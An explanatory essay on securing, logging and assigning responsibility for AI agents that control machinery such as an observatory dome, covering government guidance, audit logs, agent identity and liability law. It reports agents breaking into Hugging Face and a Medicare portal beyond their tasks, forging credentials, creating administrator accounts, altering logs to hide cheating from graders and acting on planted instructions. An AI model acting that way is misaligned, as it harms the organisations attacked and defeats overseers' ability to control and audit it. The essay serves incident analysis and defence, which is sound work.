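On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They included CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, along with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The document has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its risks and the training that staff need.
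2. Consider whether a particular use of AI in operational technology is justified, and whether an established technology would do the job.
3. Set up governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
4. Build oversight and failsafe mechanisms into the system.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce false information that sounds plausible. "Safety" here means physical safety. At an observatory, a language model could therefore choose which galaxy to observe next but shouldn't decide whether the air is dry enough to open the roof.

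The agencies also advise operators to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, partly because of delays. That reason makes sense if it means that AI may be too slow for tight control loops, but adding a human approver won't make those loops faster, since a person is usually slower than a model. The agencies recognise that problems can escalate before people become aware of them. They suggest safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and changes in the equipment's state as points where a person can intervene.

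They recommend a fallback mechanism that returns the process to traditional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to use it. Operators should also include AI failures in their safety procedures and plan how to bypass or replace the AI system. An empty site can't count on manual control, so its fallback has to be traditional automation that works without anyone travelling there.

The guidance is voluntary and doesn't override existing obligations. The agencies wrote it for critical infrastructure such as energy and water, which leaves out most observatories, but the engineering advice applies just as well to them.

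### Later guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced the guidance on agents that it had written with ASD and others. It covers agents in general and refers readers to the December document for operational technology. It recommends increasing an agent's autonomy in stages and reducing it again after failures. It also acknowledges that agents can act faster than people can monitor them.

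By default, the agencies want agents to stop and pass the problem to a person when a situation is uncertain. If the roof is open and rain is possible, an agent that stops leaves the telescope exposed. The default is safe here only if a separate controller closes the roof while the agent waits for an answer.

The *Agentic AI addendum*, which Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published for government bodies in June 2026, requires oversight by a person in the loop or on the loop, so a duty engineer who is asleep does not meet the requirement. It also combines kill switches with a return to the last known safe state, which suits machinery better than a kill switch alone.

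On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. The May guidance came earlier, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the October publication the first government effort on the risks of agents. The agencies' examples of a "control incident" include moving physical actuators without authorisation. An action caused by text an attacker planted doesn't count, because the agencies treat it as instructed. The attack that opened an apartment's windows through a calendar invitation would therefore fall outside the definition. An operator should close the windows and withdraw the agent's access whether or not the event meets the definition.

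The October document is also voluntary. It mainly concerns companies that train and test advanced agents, though it may also apply to organisations that deploy them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the document calls for a shutdown policy that covers failed monitoring as well as bad behaviour by an agent. Before a restart, staff should check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk. If a small observatory has no senior leaders available overnight, it can keep the roof closed until somebody with the authority to reopen it has read the logs.

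## Establishing who or what issued a command

Reading the logs before a restart helps only if they show which command caused the trouble and what sent it. Suppose an observatory's dome opens in the rain at 02:14 and water reaches the mirror. The observatory runs a language-model agent that photographs galaxies and logs in with the same account as the visiting astronomers. The command could have come from the agent, from an astronomer who was using the account from home that night, from an intruder with the password, or from the dome controller's fixed rule for opening in dry weather. A relay might also have stuck and powered the motor without a command.

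### Narrowing down the five possibilities

The easiest method is to start at the motor and work backwards. If the motor ran although the controller never switched it on, the fault is in the relay or the wiring. If the controller switched the motor on without receiving a command, its own rule opened the dome. If a command arrived over the network, the agent, the astronomer or an intruder sent it.

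| Possible cause | Did the controller receive a command? | Did the controller switch the motor on? | Account | Is there a matching call in the agent's log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes | Yes | Visitors | Yes |
| Astronomer | Yes | Yes | Visitors | No |
| Intruder with the password | Yes | Yes | Visitors | No |
| Fixed rule | No | Yes | None | No |
| Stuck relay | No | No | None | No |

A record separates two causes if their entries in its column differ. The controller's log separates seven of the ten possible pairs of the five causes, but it can't separate the agent, the astronomer and the intruder from one another. The account log can't either, because all three used the same account. The agent's own log separates the agent from the other two, but the astronomer and the intruder still look identical.

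In general, if n people and programs share an account, its log leaves

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs indistinguishable. With the agent, six astronomers and an intruder, that is 28.

The address of the incoming connection may help, unless the intruder works through the astronomer's own computer or all users connect through one gateway. Staff can also phone the astronomer, who may not remember clicking "open" during the night. A personal login that requires a physical security key would be much better evidence.

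The agent's log can rule out the agent only if it records everything the agent did. An agent with a command line could write a program at 21:00 that opens the dome five hours later. A search of the log around 02:14 would find nothing, so investigators need to look for tasks scheduled earlier in the night.

More than one of the five may also be involved. If the agent disabled the fixed rule's rain check at 22:00, the rule opened the dome, but only because of the agent's change. If an intruder hid an instruction in a message that the agent read, the agent sent the command, but the intruder caused it. The log should therefore record changes to rules and limits and the text the agent read, as well as commands.

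### What a usable record contains

For the opening at 02:14, a good record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity | The galaxy-survey agent, working for a named astronomer |
| Instruction and inputs | "Resume when the weather is dry", and a weather reading of "dry" from 02:05 |
| Model and configuration | The model's exact version, its standing instructions and version 14 of the limits file |
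| Command | "Open dome", number 8812 |
| Approval | Up to five openings in dry weather, of which this was the third |
| Controller's receipt | Command 8812 arrived at 02:14:02 and the motor started at 02:14:03 |
| Independent measurement | A switch on the shutter left its "closed" position at 02:14:05 |

With these entries, an investigator could work out the cause fairly quickly. The agent did open the dome, but its weather reading was nine minutes old, and the program that checked the approval used the same reading. The staff need to repair the weather feed and make both programs reject old readings. If the inputs had not been recorded, the staff might have concluded that the agent had misjudged the rain. They might then have replaced the model, which would have left the fault in place.

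The last entry should come from something other than the motor's controller, because a receipt shows only that a command arrived. A broken cable could still have left the dome shut, or the dome could have opened earlier for another reason.

Tong and colleagues log most of these entries at the Ganyu solar telescope. Wang and colleagues write every call and authorisation decision in their ion-trap system to an append-only log.

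### Signatures, clocks and protected logs

A digital signature ties a command to a particular sender. The sender uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute the signature from the command's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. If someone changes "close" to "open" in transit, the check fails. The signed contents should include a command number and an expiry time, or an intruder could record a valid "open dome" command and send it again when it's raining.

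Many older controllers can't check signatures. A gateway can check them instead, provided that the controller accepts commands only from the gateway. The controller's log will then show the gateway as the sender of every command, so the gateway has to record whose signature it checked for each one.

A signature shows which key was used, but not who or what used it. OpenAI's technical report on its agents' July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face describes how agents found a signing key on one of OpenAI's own servers and used it to forge an administrator's credential, which the server accepted. On 19 July, agents based on a different model recovered the key from files left behind by the earlier activity and forged another credential. Both credentials would have passed a signature check, and an investigator couldn't have determined from the key alone which model had forged which.

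An observatory's agent should never hold its own signing key. A separate program can hold the key, sign the agent's requests and log each one. An intruder who controls the agent's computer could still request signatures from that program, but couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

Clocks matter when investigators have to put events from different logs in order. If two clocks can be wrong by up to e₁ and e₂, the order of two events is certain only when

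|t₁ − t₂| > e₁ + e₂,

where t₁ and t₂ are the recorded times. Suppose the agent's log shows an "open" call at 02:13:58 and the astronomer's computer shows one at 02:14:01. With clocks that may each be five seconds out, either could have come first. With errors of 10 milliseconds, the agent's call clearly did. Ordinary network time synchronisation is usually accurate enough for this, and many observatories already have a satellite clock because they need precise time to point the telescope.

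When several commands arrive close together, you can't match each one to its effect by timestamp, even with accurate clocks. It's more reliable to give each command a number when the sender creates it and copy that number into every later log entry, as with 8812 in the example.

The logs also have to be protected from the agent. OpenAI found that the models involved in the July attack sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, mainly to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors relied on. This is encouraging evidence for storing logs where the agent can't write to them, although a successful attempt would have been harder to observe.

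A chain of fingerprints makes tampering visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short code that changes completely if one character changes. Each log entry rₙ gets a code

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ),

which depends on the entry and on the code before it. If someone alters entry 500, the codes from there onwards no longer match. Someone who controls the whole file could recalculate all of them, so a second computer should store the latest code every minute. After that, only entries from the last minute could change unnoticed.

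The chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. A regular "still running" entry at least exposes a period when logging stopped.

### Giving an agent its own identity

Most proposals for agent identity start from OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act on a person's account without the password. A 2020 extension, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the program is indistinguishable from the person it acts for, while under delegation the credential identifies both.

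*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language-model agents. One credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user allows the agent to do. For the dome, the third could permit openings in dry weather until dawn. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, also favours delegation over impersonation. It considers existing methods workable for agents within one organisation but less suitable when agents pass work to other agents across several organisations.

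MCP's June 2025 specification forbids a tool server from forwarding the credential it received to another service, partly because that service's logs could then show the wrong sender. But the specification makes authorisation optional, so a dome tool can comply with it and still accept commands from any program that can reach the tool.

In February 2026 the US standards institute NIST proposed a demonstration project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. In its concept paper, NIST asks how to keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions and link those actions to a person's authorisation. The proposal is an early step and mainly concerns agents in office systems.

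This identification does not automatically extend to old machinery. A credential may identify the agent and the astronomer up to the gateway, but a basic Modbus command has no field for either. Tracing a motor command back to the astronomer then depends on the gateway's log.

A small observatory can give the agent its own account without waiting for a new standard. This would take a few minutes and would distinguish the agent's commands from those of the astronomer or an intruder using the visitors' password. The agent must not be able to create more accounts. During its response to the July attack, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

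### How long attribution took in two computer intrusions

Two cases from 2026 show how attribution works when the evidence is spread across organisations. Neither involved machinery.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events and reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days. The company could tell which credentials the attacker had touched and that an AI agent system had run the attack, but not which model the system used.

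OpenAI had the missing evidence but didn't know it either. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems two days later, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files from an account the agents had used for storage on a third company's service.

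OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account in its own investigation. By the end of that day, OpenAI had evidence that its agents may have been responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

The match is convincing because three separate details agreed. Making it required both companies' records. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the companies' first public accounts described materially different routes into Hugging Face, probably because each had seen only part of the attack.

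Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in the logs, so it switched to a model on its own computers. An observatory that expects to use AI to investigate an intrusion should test in advance whether its model can process logs that contain attack commands.

The second case took much longer. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

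| Event | Australian date | Days after access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The team confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |

The access happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time. Two accurate logs could therefore give different dates, which is a good reason to record the time zone.

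OpenAI traced the access by searching billions of its own past training and evaluation runs. It had begun the review because of the Hugging Face attack, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find the Medicare access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian systems hadn't detected it and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why.

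Finding the incident took 54 days. OpenAI then recorded it internally and sent an email 29 days later, to an address for security tips from the public. OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled the response better.

OpenAI also changed its description of the damage. In its 10 September email, quoted by Information Age, it reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In its 28 September statement, relayed by IT-Online, it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. An early reconstruction can be wrong even when the investigator has the agent's own records.

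An open dome is easier to notice than a visit to a web portal, so an observatory would probably discover it within hours. But a lesser fault, such as a command that slightly damages a motor every night, might go unnoticed for weeks. If the staff delete logs after 30 days and discover the fault on day 54, the logs from when it began will be gone. If the agent runs on a developer's computers, the operator also needs its own copy of the prompts and responses, or an agreement that the developer will keep them and hand them over.

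### What a complete log can't explain

In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew the agent's task, which according to IT-Online was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The task explains why the agent was looking for health statistics, but not why it broke into a server when it was supposed to need only published data. Similarly, the dome's record shows that the agent received a dry reading and sent "open", but it doesn't prove that the reading was the reason.

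An agent's written reasoning provides some evidence of why it issued a command. OpenAI says its models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the graders, which helped its investigators. But models can leave out what influenced them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, describes tests in which models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint to the answer in the prompt. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but an investigator can't assume that an input had no effect just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

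Asking the agent the next morning why it opened the dome provides even weaker evidence. The model's answer may sound like a memory, but it is new text, probably composed from the same log that the investigator can read.

Replaying the decision is more useful, though it may not produce the same result. Language models often choose their words partly at random. Even with the randomness off, answers can vary because of small rounding differences that depend on how many other requests the server is processing. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. After they changed the software to remove the rounding differences, all 1,000 answers were identical. An operator can make this change on its own computers, but usually not on a commercial service,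 where the developer may also have withdrawn the old model. Replaying a decision by an agent that learns from experience, like the ones at Ganyu, also requires a saved copy of its memory from that night.

An agent may have issued a command even if a replay doesn't reproduce it. As with the command tests at Ganyu, if the dome stayed shut in all 50 replays, the model could still open it in up to about 6% of runs.

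Replays are better for comparing inputs. With a simulated dome, the staff could run the decision 100 times with the old "dry" reading and 100 times with a current reading of rain. If the agent opened the dome 90 times in the first set and 3 times in the second, the old reading very probably contributed to the opening at 02:14. The 3 openings would also need an explanation, since the agent would have opened the dome despite a current reading of rain.

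## Who answers for what the agent did

Replays might show that an old "dry" reading led the agent to open the dome at 02:14, but that would not determine who should pay for the wet mirror. A command caused the damage if the mirror would have stayed dry without it. A person is to blame if they acted wrongly and have no good excuse. A person or organisation is liable if the law can make them pay.

Different parties often cause the damage, deserve the blame and have to pay. A technician who skips a safety check is to blame for skipping it even if no damage follows. An employer usually has to pay for harm its staff cause at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. An AI agent can cause damage, but it has no money and punishing it would achieve nothing, so either people and organisations take the blame and pay, or nobody does.

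### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for some of what learning machines do. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose what to do. A maker passes control to the user through an operating manual that describes how the machine will behave. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is, because candles don't normally explode.

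Matthias then imagines a Mars rover that learns. It stores images of the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover collected the misleading data on Mars. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

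The perception agents at the Ganyu solar telescope resemble his rover because their advice changes with experience. Many language-model agents don't learn from one night to the next, but nobody can predict all their commands either, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on learning.

Responsibility depends on which decision people need to control. The staff of an observatory can't predict every command, but they chose to connect the agent to the dome and to leave the site empty. Matthias mentions in a footnote that a company might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as a different point, though it seems to be the main one for an observatory. He also says that society can't do without learning machines because simpler programs can't handle the tasks. That is doubtful for observatories, since STELLA has run on fixed rules since 2006.

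Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. This makes the gap look wider than it is, because the law can require a company to pay for a defective product even if none of its staff were to blame.

### Replies to Matthias

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that most automated machines don't have the kind of independence that a responsibility gap requires. People set their goals and supervise them, so he treats what the machines do as a collaboration with people. He compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started and supervises the robbery, so the adult is responsible. He adds that unpredictability alone is no excuse, since someone who knowingly uses dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising program is responsible for the harm it does.

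To find the person most responsible, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who broadly understands how it works. At an unattended observatory, these questions lead to different people. The astronomer chose the galaxies, the operator set the limits, the developer understands the model best, and the duty engineer could stop the agent but is asleep. Nyholm argues persuasively that somebody is responsible, but his questions don't settle how responsible each person is. He says that dividing responsibility between a car's owner and its maker is very difficult, and doesn't attempt it.

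His argument also relies on supervision, and an unattended site has little of it. He accepts that real gaps could appear if people lost control of a machine and couldn't stop it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that both Matthias and those who dismiss him have too narrow a view of the problem. They describe four gaps, each of which could occur at an observatory:

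- **Culpability:** nobody is fairly to blame for the harm. Several people may each have made a reasonable choice that was dangerous only in combination with the others.
- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain their actions to one another. The astronomer can't tell a colleague why the agent opened the dome.
- **Public accountability:** citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. A state-funded observatory may have none to give if a private company holds the model's records.
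- **Active responsibility:** people don't realise that preventing the harm is their job, or they lack the means or motivation to do it. The operator assumes that the developer tested the limits, and the developer assumes that the operator did.

Culpability gaps existed before learning machines, because large organisations have always spread decisions among many people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that AI adds opacity and makes the problem more visible. This account fits an observatory better than the Mars rover example does, since most mistakes in an observatory's access lists and limits would be ordinary human ones.

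The gap in active responsibility is probably the most useful of the four for an operator to consider, because staff can close it before anything breaks by writing down who checks each limit. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against expecting new liability rules to solve everything. For example, the astronomer could be paid for the mirror and still not know why the dome opened.

Philosophers still disagree about the concept of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing it with two narrower ideas, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) argues that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in any advanced technology.

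### Blaming the nearest person

People sometimes blame a person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

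Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Investigators traced the fault to the software, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish notes that months of inquiry came before the publicity, and that the technicians running the machine couldn't have known anything was wrong. She expects scapegoating mainly right after a well-publicised accident.

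An observatory could create a scapegoat in advance by naming its duty engineer as the person responsible for the agent. The engineer would usually respond too late to keep the rain out, and so would be blamed for damage they could not prevent.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over if it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and described the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

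| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down. |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg. It classifies her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent, too late for its permitted braking to prevent it. |
| About 1 | The driver looks up. |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer left. |

Uber's design ruled out emergency braking that would only reduce the force of a crash, and relied on the driver instead. At 1.2 seconds, no driver could have done much. The car had been travelling at 45 miles per hour, about 20 metres per second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs

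20 × 1.5 + 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 59 metres

to stop. At a steady 20 metres per second, this means seeing Herzberg about three seconds before the impact. That is a plausible distance on a lit road, though a person may see less at night than the car's sensors do. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. It had also stopped sending a second employee in each car, and it rarely checked the recordings that would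 have shown whether drivers were watching the road.

A "probable cause" isn't a verdict. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. That office had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

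The parties still disagreed about what she had been doing. The authorities said she was watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at Uber's messaging program on a work phone. They also argued that, with only one employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. The company was not criminally charged, but the driver was convicted.

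Several people could have prevented the death by ordinary means, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. Nyholm's approach fits better, since the dispute was about which people were responsible. Elish's account, written before the NTSB's final report and the plea, fits only in part. Vasquez had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch, so she had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. But the NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber had removed the safeguards that would have made her lapse less dangerous. It was reasonable to blame her, but wrong to treat her as the only person who had failed.

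A duty engineer asleep at home is much less able to intervene than Vasquez was, so at an unattended observatory more of the blame should go to whoever decided that the engineer was an adequate safeguard.

### Whether an agent can be "rogue"

In 2026, news reports described the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as "rogue". Critics say the word hides choices made by the people who set the agents' limits. Its defenders say it describes behaviour that nobody instructed or foresaw.

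The critics are right that an agent acts through access that people gave it or failed to block. "Rogue agent forges credential" and "company leaves signing key within agent's reach" both describe the forgery in the July attack, but only the second includes something the company could have fixed beforehand. The word "rogue" is especially misleading for the observatory agent that switches off a weather sensor with an account the staff gave it.

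The defenders are right that poor limits don't explain everything. In AISI's cyber test, some agents went beyond the networks that, according to OpenAI, their instructions permitted. A report that mentioned only the poor limits would omit that the agents had acted against their instructions. The developer needs to know this to improve the model, and other operators need to know it to judge the risk.

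However, an action can be foreseeable even if nobody instructed it. Before the summer of 2026, a company might have said that it didn't expect an agent to break into an outside organisation while doing another task, but that would be much harder to say now. Courts also tend to ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone predicted the exact sequence of events. For example, an operator that connects an agent to a dome can foresee that the dome might open when it shouldn't, even if it can't foresee why.

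The agents also aren't a clear case of lost control, which Nyholm concedes could create a real responsibility gap. They ran on OpenAI's computers and the company could stop them, although it couldn't act on the Hugging Face attack until it knew its agents were involved.

Three US agencies used the term "control incident" in October 2026. This term is better because it describes an event without blaming the machine. A report can then cover separately what the agent did, what its instructions were, and who set its limits.

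### What four laws would cover

The law already deals with some of these questions, though new rules on AI and machinery cover less than a reader would expect from their names. The observatory here is a research site with paid staff.

| Law | Date | Would it help the observatory recover the cost of a damaged telescope? |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes, by removing one defence, if the case is under California law |
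| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | No, because the telescope is professional property |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Not directly, because it sets safety requirements |
| EU AI Act, critical-infrastructure category | Duties deferred to 2 December 2027 | No, because observatories aren't in the category |

Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an agent at a Californian observatory ruined a visiting team's camera, neither the observatory nor the agent's developer could defend against a claim by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

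AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable, so the visiting team would still have to prove its case, for instance by showing that the observatory was careless. The observatory could not defend itself by saying that the agent did it, but it could still argue that something else caused the damage, that another party was at fault, or that no reasonable operator would have foreseen it. Because that last argument may succeed, AB 316 closes only part of Matthias's gap.

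The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, without proof that they were careless. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and manufacturers remain responsible for defects that their own updates introduce. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely. This could help a claimant who can't inspect a language model's internals.

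Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A research institute on Tenerife couldn't use it to recover the cost of a mirror or lost survey data. If a defective dome controller crushed an engineer's arm, the engineer could claim for the injury. An amateur astronomer could also claim if a separately bought agent wrecked their private telescope. If the telescope's maker had built the agent in, the amateur couldn't claim for the telescope, because the directive excludes damage to a product caused by a component that the product's manufacturer integrated.

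Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt. Products already on the market by 9 December 2026 remain under the older rules. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on each country's law.

The Machinery Regulation will probably cover new motorised mounts and domes in the EU. It exempts machinery built for research and temporary use in laboratories, but a permanent telescope is unlikely to qualify. An observatory that builds a dome drive for its own use can count as the manufacturer and have to meet the requirements itself.

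One of those requirements covers machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy. The control system mustn't make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. It is uncertain whether "self-evolving" includes a language model that doesn't learn while it works. The agents at Ganyu do learn from experience, so they fit the wording better, but they don't work in Europe.

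Older telescopes, such as those at STELLA, don't have to meet the new rules just because the date has passed. The rules could apply after a substantial modification, which can be a digital change. Adding an agent that only chooses targets probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification. Giving it control of the roof might, if that created a hazard the manufacturer hadn't planned for and required changes to the safety controls.

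The AI Act's category covers AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Observatories aren't on the list. The Act also exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which might cover an agent that an observatory built for itself. The duties for listed systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them until December 2027.

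For most damage to a research telescope, the contracts between the parties, the insurance policy, and the ordinary law of negligence therefore determine who answers for it.

### Three ways to damage the same telescope

Suppose rain or wind through an open dome does €200,000 of damage. The agent sent the "open" command each time, but different people made the mistake behind it. The likely division of responsibility is:

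| What went wrong | Most of the blame | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The operator gave the agent access to the dome, which its task didn't need. | Operator | Operator or its insurer |
| The developer's software ignored a limit. | Developer, if it had promised to enforce the limit | Developer, up to any limit in the contract |
| A contractor set the command gate wrongly. | Contractor, with a share for the operator if it never tested the gate | Contractor and operator |

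**Excess access.** The staff gave the agent the visitors' account because that was quick. American courts sometimes judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the average harm it would prevent. Leaving the precaution out is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If a restricted account takes €50 of staff time and would remove a 1% chance of the damage, then P × L is €2,000, and the operator should have created the account. The 1% is a guess, but the conclusion would hold for any probability above 0.025%.

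The developer might share the blame if its installation guide told operators to use an account with full access. The duty engineer shouldn't be blamed for failing to stop a command that caused damage within seconds. If the telescope belongs to the operator, there may be nobody to sue, and the main question is whether the insurance covers the loss.

Suppose the operator sets 80% as the highest humidity at which the dome may open, and an update breaks the check in the developer's software that should enforce this limit. This is an ordinary software defect, and the operator has a strong claim if the contract promised the check. The contract may cap the damages the developer owes at, say, a year's fees. An operator with no independent watchdog might recover less, because the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology advised facilities to have a fallback.

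Responsibility shifts if the limit was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. Developers and operators both know that language models don't always follow instructions, so an operator who relied on that sentence took a known risk. But the operator had a better reason to rely on it if the developer had advertised that its agent always obeys such limits. It isn't settled whether a model that fails to follow a plain-language limit counts as defective. Under the Product Liability Directive, the test is the safety that people are entitled to expect, which depends partly on how the maker presents the product.

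**A misconfigured gate.** The operator wants the gate to block the dome from opening when the wind reaches 20 metres per second. The contractor converts this to 72 kilometres per hour and enters "72", but the gate is set to metres per second, so it allows the dome to open in almost any storm. The contractor made the mistake, though the operator could have found it by sending one test command with a simulated wind of 25 metres per second.

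Now suppose the €200,000 loss is a visiting university's camera. A court finds the contractor 70% responsible and the operator 30%. In some legal systems, the university can collect the full amount from either of them. If it collects from the operator, the contractor owes the operator €140,000. But if their contract limits the contractor's liability to €50,000, the operator still bears

€200,000 − €50,000 = €150,000,

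or 75% of the loss for 30% of the fault.

These divisions all depend on records that show who granted the access, wrote the limit or changed the gate. Even with good records, a court would have little precedent for dividing fault when the agent also behaved oddly. In the storm, the agent sent a command to open a dome, and the gate failed to stop it. The operator could argue that a competent agent would have checked the wind, and the developer could reply that the operator installed the gate because it knew the agent might not.
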